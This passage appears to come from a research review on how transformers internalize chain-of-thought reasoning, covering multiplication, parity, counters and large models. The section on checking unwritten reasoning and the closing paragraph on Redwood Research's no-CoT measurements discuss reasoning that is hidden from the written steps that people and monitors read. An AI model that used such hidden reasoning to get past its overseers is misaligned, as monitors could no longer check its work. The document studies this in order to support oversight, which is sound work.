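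Written steps can supervise a model's training and serve as its scratchpad. The network with the added loss never had a scratchpad, even early in training, so supervision of the intermediate results was enough to learn this task.

The added loss still gives the network a lot of help. Someone who knew the algorithm had to choose the running sum and supply its correct value for every column of every training problem. Stepwise internalization requires less insight into the network because it uses ordinary worked solutions and leaves the network to learn its own internal method.

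### Whether a larger model would help

Bai and colleagues also trained a network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer in the ordinary way. It stalled on the same middle digits and scored about 1%, so they concluded that scaling does not help. *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, a UChicago Computer Science article about the study, goes further and describes the model as trapped no matter how long it trains or how large it gets.

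Other experiments contradict the stronger claim. All the models in this table answered 4 × 4 problems without written steps, and none had been trained on written steps.

| Model | Layers | Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, small | 2 | 80,800 | 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, large | 12 | 80,800 | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, Deng and colleagues | 12 | 808,000 | 29% |
| GPT-2 Medium, Deng and colleagues | 24 | 808,000 | 76% |
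| GPT-2 Large, Deng and colleagues | 36 | 808,000 | 34% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, no spaces | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, spaces between digits | 6 | 1,000,000 | 89% |

The GPT-2 models were trained on ten times as much data as Bai and colleagues' networks. Size alone cannot explain GPT-2 Medium's 76%, because GPT-2 Large did much worse. GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, beat the 12-layer network by 28 points, so the additional data, the pretraining or both must have helped. The MathGLM models, which were trained on mixed lengths, did improve steadily with size, from 80% at 100 million parameters to 95% at 2 billion.

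Data and format can matter more than size. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer network from random weights on 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits. In a plain format, it solved 8% of 4 × 4 problems. When they padded all numbers to the same length with zeros and reversed the digits of the product, it solved 100% of both 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 problems. Bai and colleagues also used fixed-length numbers with reversed digits, so the different outcome is most likely due to the easy short problems and larger training set that Shen and colleagues used.

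Satariyan and colleagues changed the format in another way, by putting a space token between digits. In the compact format, which has no spaces, one hidden state has to represent the digit just written and predict the next one. A space gives each prediction its own position, which may be why spaces helped, but they did not test this against other explanations. Three runs with spaces scored 78%, 80% and 89%, but they ran the compact format only once. Even with spaces, the network learned the middle digits last.

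Bai and colleagues identified an obstacle that ordinary training can overcome under better conditions. In their 12-layer experiment, the extra layers did not help with this format and amount of data.

### Is the long-range dependency a mirage?

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that multiplication inherently requires links between distant digits. In Wei's view, the need for them arises from writing the numbers in a single line and processing them with a transformer.

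Wei arranges the products of two binary numbers' bits in a grid, with $a_i b_j$ in row i and column j. At each step, the values move diagonally toward the first column, where they add up, and each carry moves down one cell. Every cell needs information only from its immediate neighbors. Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies the same local rule to every cell, to carry out these steps using 321 parameters. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it correctly multiplied every test pair, up to 4,096 bits per number.

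This is good evidence that the difficulty depends on the representation, but the automaton gets a lot of help. The grid already contains every partial product, so the network never has to find the pairs of digits that Bai and colleagues' network collects through attention. Its training data also include the correct next state of the grid, which is closer to explicit CoT than to training on answers alone. Information still has to cross the grid one cell at a time, and the 4,096-bit problems took 4,106 steps, which a two-layer transformer cannot perform. Wei also acknowledges that the experiments cover only binary numbers and that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

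The grid layout alone was not enough for transformers, which learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the rule repeatedly. Wei takes this to suggest that representation and architecture have to match. A transformer trained on a line of digits still needs the long-range links, however, and Wei agrees that they are real in that setting. The objection therefore corrects the idea that multiplication is hard in itself, but leaves Bai and colleagues' explanation of their network's failure largely intact. Wei also notes that transformers can learn multiplication at a fixed length, citing *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, which raised accuracy on 5 × 5 from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the digits, adding layers and using a larger share of simple problems.

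### Checking reasoning that is no longer written

In 2023, Deng and colleagues listed the loss of readable reasoning as a limitation of implicit CoT. With explicit CoT, a reader can check whether 48 and 360 are correct, but an internalized model outputs only 408. Probes recovered part of the missing calculation, but under unusually favorable conditions. The network had two layers, and the researchers could compute the right running sum for every problem and fit the probe to it. They also had to think of looking for column totals, which never appeared in the training text. For a word problem with several valid solutions, it is much less clear what a probe should look for.

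In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) detected internalized reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote irrelevant text before its answers. They replaced that text with other irrelevant text and measured how little the answer's probability changed. This test does not show what the model computed internally.

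## Why gradual removal makes hard tasks learnable, and how well the result generalizes

Direct training can fail because the network cannot represent a solution, or because training does not find one that it could represent. The multiplication experiments suggest the second cause, since the same two-layer network failed or succeeded depending on how it was trained. In other experiments the cause is harder to identify. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on invented facts and on questions that chain two facts together. The training data included every individual fact, but the chained questions covered only 90% of the entities. Networks trained on answers alone got 100% on chains of those entities and 0% on chains of the rest. Networks trained with written steps got 100% on both. The networks trained on answers alone may have memorized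 the chains instead of learning to combine facts, or they may have had no good way to look up two facts in one pass.

The parity task removes this ambiguity because its direct solution is very simple. The input is a string of n random bits, and the answer is 1 if a certain k of them include an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Those k positions are the same in every example, and the learner has to work out which they are from the strings and answers alone.

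### Learning parity one bit at a time

Suppose n is 8 and the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8. In the string 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, those positions contain 1, 1, 1 and 0. That makes three ones, so the answer is 1.

There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and for n = 30 and k = 16 there are about 145 million. A learner that has found positions 2, 3 and 5 but not 8 predicts the answer correctly only half the time, because position 8 is as likely to contain a 1 as a 0. Partial progress therefore does not reduce the error, so training has no gradient to follow.

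*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 theorem that makes this precise. When k grows in proportion to n and the gradients contain small errors, no gradient method with a polynomial number of examples and updates can do appreciably better than guessing. The barrier is specific to gradient-based learning. Each error-free example is a linear equation about the hidden positions, and Gaussian elimination solves such equations quickly.

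Written steps give the learner partial parities, each of which includes one more hidden position:

| Step | Positions included | Partial parity |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 1 |
| z₂ | 2, 3 | 0 |
| z₃ | 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| z₄ (the answer) | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1 |

The model has to find only one new position per step, both when the steps are written out and when training removes them from the left. Once z₁ is gone, the model has to produce z₂ directly after the question. It has already learned that position 2 matters, and if it keeps predicting the bit in position 2, it is wrong exactly when position 3 contains a 1. It can therefore find the missing position from its errors, with only eight candidates to compare. It finds position 5 the same way when z₂ is removed, and position 8 when z₃ is removed.

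### Two proofs for simplified transformers

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that this works for a one-layer transformer that loses one step at a time. Their model's output after the last input bit is

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_j x_j\right),$$

where W holds the attention weights that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed function that equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. Weights of 1 at the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere give the right answer. The proof guarantees that, with high probability, k training phases produce a model that is correct for every possible input. Each phase needs a number of updates proportional to n and a number of examples that grows roughly with n³.

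The researchers fixed much of this model by hand. Its attention depends only on token position and omits the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. The feed-forward network already computes parity, so training only has to find the right positions. The proof also relies on rounding the weights to whole numbers after each phase, although a test with n = 20 and k = 9 succeeded without rounding.

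Huang and colleagues published a proof for a deeper network in May, a month before the first version of this one. Their steps form a tree. In the example, the parity of positions 2 and 3 is 0, that of positions 5 and 8 is 1, and combining the two gives the answer, 1. A tree over k bits has log₂ k levels of combinations, and the network has one layer for each. Training starts with the whole tree visible, then blanks out one level per stage from the bottom up. For k = 16, the model predicts 15 values in the first stage, then 7, then 3, then only the answer. Removing the values one by one would take 15 stages instead of four. In the proof, each stage needs a single weight update and slightly more than n² examples.

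This model also has many fixed parts:

- Gates switch each layer on only at its own level of the tree.
- An attention mask lets each value depend only on lower levels.
- A set function, in place of the feed-forward network, combines two bits into their parity.
- The value and output matrices are fixed, and every update ends with rounding the attention weights to whole numbers.

None of this reveals the hidden positions, but it builds in the tree's structure. Blank tokens also replace the removed steps, so the finished model still has 15 extra positions for computation, although it processes them all in one pass. Deng and colleagues' original procedure shortens the text instead.

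Huang and colleagues tested a four-layer version with n = 30 and k = 16. The error jumped each time a level disappeared and then quickly fell again. After 2,000 updates the model got every validation problem right.

Both proofs show that gradual removal can get around a barrier that stops direct training. An ordinary transformer is harder to train, since it has to learn its feed-forward networks as well as its attention.

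### Experiments with simple machines

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with no parts fixed by hand, to simulate semiautomata, which are simple machines whose next state depends on the current state and the next input symbol. Most of the semiautomata were counters, which add each input to the current state and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the counter's order. A counter of order 3 that starts at 0 and receives 2, 2 and 1 passes through the states 2, 1 and 2. The written steps are these intermediate states, and the answer is the final one.

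The main experiments used four-layer networks, sequences of 15, 20 or 25 inputs, and 30 random seeds per setting. Each run on a counter used 6.4 million freshly generated sequences. The researchers counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%, because networks either learned the task well or stayed at chance. Training with written states succeeded, but training without them from the start failed. Deleting the states one at a time often produced networks that gave the right final state immediately. This also worked for a machine that rearranges three objects, where the order of the inputs matters.

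Even one layer was enough for some counters, although the one-layer network for the counter of order 3 was very wide, with 512 attention heads. More heads generally made success more likely.

The researchers compared three ways of removing the states. The table shows what each would leave at the third stage for a sequence of six inputs, where q₆ is the answer.

| Curriculum | States still written | Result |
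|---|---|---|
| Left | q₃ q₄ q₅ q₆ | About a third of runs succeeded on counters of order 3, 5 and 7 |
| Right | q₁ q₂ q₃ q₆ | Every run failed on the same counters |
| Inductive | q₃ q₆ | Worked better than left removal in very shallow networks |

The new inductive curriculum makes the network combine more and more inputs in one step. Right removal fails, as Deng and colleagues also found in multiplication. They suspected that the model had too few positions to compute in. Tsilivis and colleagues instead argue that because the same feed-forward network serves every position, it must learn where to make a simple one-step update and where to combine many inputs. With left removal, it always combines them right after the question, but with right removal, the position changes at every stage. Both explanations could be true.

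### Are the steps stored in depth or in width?

The 2023 distillation method was based on the idea that reasoning could move "vertically" into the layers. If each hidden step needed its own layer, a four-layer network could not replace 24 written states. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers on a counter of order 7 with 25 inputs. They held the parameter count at about 5, 12 or 20 million, so the deeper networks were narrower. Width helped more than depth at every size, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. Counters of order 11 and 13 gave similar results.

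Other experiments support the view that the model reasons vertically, from layer to layer. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers had to grow with the number of chained facts. In Huang and colleagues' trained network, each layer attends to the two values it has to combine, but the gates and mask had assigned the levels to the layers in advance.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, because their network had no such assignment. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model, without written steps, on equations such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It solved 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. The researchers replaced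 hidden states with ones from slightly different problems and measured the effect on the answer, which showed that intermediate results moved up through the layers as the model worked through the equations.

The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. A counter's final state depends only on the sum of its inputs, and attention can collect many inputs at once. A chain of facts can't be handled this way, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. In Lin and colleagues' equations, subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it. Tsilivis and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that every semiautomaton has a shallow solution, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. One weakness of their comparison is that very deep, narrow networks can be hard to train for reasons unrelated to where they store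 intermediate results.

Counters of prime order were also harder to internalize, and those of order 11 and 13 failed more often than those of order 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can split some counters into smaller ones. For example, it can get the remainder after division by 15 by tracking the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 and combining them. They proved that the network width needed grows with the sum of these factors, which is 8 for order 15 but 13 for order 13. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 16 is a power of 2 and does not split in this way, so by their formula order 16 should need more width than order 13.

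### The cost on unfamiliar inputs

Internalized networks did worse when the inputs changed. Every input symbol was equally likely during training, but larger symbols were more common in the out-of-distribution test. Networks that wrote their steps lost little or no accuracy, but internalized networks passed the test much less often. In runs with counters of order 3 and 4, accuracy on this test fell as training removed more steps. Adding layers helped for order 2 but not for orders 3 and 5.

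A counter of order 3 shows why this might happen. With 25 equally likely inputs of 0, 1 or 2, the total averages 25 and is usually close to that. In the shifted test it averages 40, which is 3.7 standard deviations higher. A network that writes each state only adds two small numbers at a time, and every combination appears often in training, but a network that works from the total, or from large parts of it, has seen few totals near 40. Tsilivis and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that the feed-forward network has trouble learning a reliable remainder operation over many inputs at once. In their parity proof, the feed-forward network is fixed and correct from the start, which would explain why the proof can guarantee the right answer for every input.

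Their formal definition of internalization requires the faster model to match the step-writing model on every input, not only on inputs like those in training. By that standard, the semiautomaton networks did not fully internalize the procedure.

Lin and colleagues describe one such shortcut in more detail. When they trained the same kind of model on equations in random order, its accuracy on five-step problems dropped from 100% to about 40%. Most errors came from problems in which a variable is subtracted. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, a model can ignore the variables and chain the numbers with the signs in front of them: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the same shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the correct result is −1.

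The table shows accuracy on five-step problems after training on shuffled equations. The equations in the test problems were in the order of calculation, so their order did not make the problems difficult.

| Equations that subtract a variable | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 3% |

Large models had the same weakness. Without written steps, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved nearly all three-step problems in which no variable was subtracted, but only about 30% of those in which two were. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

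The paper's title is too sweeping, since the model trained on ordered equations did calculate step by step and could handle longer problems. Lin and colleagues think even this model depended on a fixed pattern, because it never had to search for the variable it needed. None of their models learned by stepwise internalization, so the subtraction test is only indirect evidence about that method. The counter experiments, which are direct evidence, show a similar loss.

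### Training on all the stages at once

Tsilivis and colleagues found that the order of the stages is not essential. They trained transformers on counters with a random mixture of all the stages, so that some examples contained every state and others only the last. A special token after the question indicated how long the answer should be. Trained on as many examples in total as the curriculum used, the networks could either answer directly or write out every state.

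When these networks wrote their states, they did better on unfamiliar inputs than networks trained by the curriculum, whose final stage contains no steps. The mixture also requires no removal schedule. However, the improvement on unfamiliar inputs comes from writing the steps, which is slower than answering directly.

The approach also worked outside transformers. The researchers gave a simple feed-forward network 25 bits, 12 of which determined the parity, and made 10% of the training answers wrong. Elimination no longer works with such errors, and the general problem has no known efficient algorithm. Direct training failed here too. The network succeeded when the researchers gave it the partial parities as extra inputs and replaced them with random noise during training, either gradually or in a random mixture of stages.

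These results suggest that training needs examples with only a few missing steps, and that the exact order of the examples matters less. Deng and colleagues' removal smoothing, which occasionally deletes a token early, mixes examples in the same way but to a lesser extent.

### Evidence from larger models

Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, applied a different method to much larger models. Veselka fine-tuned Qwen3 VL 32B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B, two open-weight models that can read page images, to write down relevant evidence from a document before answering. A control token in the prompt switched this behavior on. Veselka then moved the original weights only part of the way toward the fine-tuned ones:

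$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

With α = 0.5, Mistral usually wrote out its reasoning, averaged 1,637 tokens per response and scored 47.6 on MMLongBenchDoc, a test of questions about long documents. With α = 0.25, it averaged 132 tokens and scored 47.5. The original model scored 39.9, and a version trained on the same answers without the evidence scored 43.0.

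Removing the control token lowered the short-answer model's score to 45.4 and Qwen's from 55.8 to 52.4. Veselka concludes that the models carry out some hidden version of the procedure when they answer, and have not merely learned better answers from the extra training text. Veselka acknowledges that this conclusion rests on the models' behavior, and nobody traced the computation inside the network. Qwen's responses were also longer than those of a version trained without the evidence (250 tokens against 141), so some of the reasoning may still have been visible.

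Scale does not remove the need for written steps on every task. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three problems:

- Does a string contain more ones than zeros?
- Do two numbers in a list combine with the last one to give a multiple of a given number?
- Does a path connect two points in a network of one-way links?

With reasoning turned off, accuracy fell rapidly to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to input size. Some easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, needed no reasoning tokens.

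The researchers also proved that the three problems require a number of steps at least proportional to the input length in an abstract model that limits how much information can pass from earlier to later text in one pass. Parity is easy in that model because a single bit can summarize everything so far. It is ideal for gradual removal because it is hard to learn but takes little computation. A curriculum can help training find a solution only if one pass is enough to carry it out. It is uncertain whether GPT-5.2 had reached such a limit, since it had no special training to answer these problems directly.

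The AI safety organization Redwood Research made a broader measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and using software tools. Prompts and restricted output formats kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. The researchers rated the difficulty of questions partly by how long people take to solve them. They recommend that AI companies track the results, because a model can do at least this much reasoning without it appearing in the written steps that people or monitoring systems read. The benchmarks measure how well models answer directly, however they learned to do so, so the results don't show how much more a model could do after training with gradual removal.
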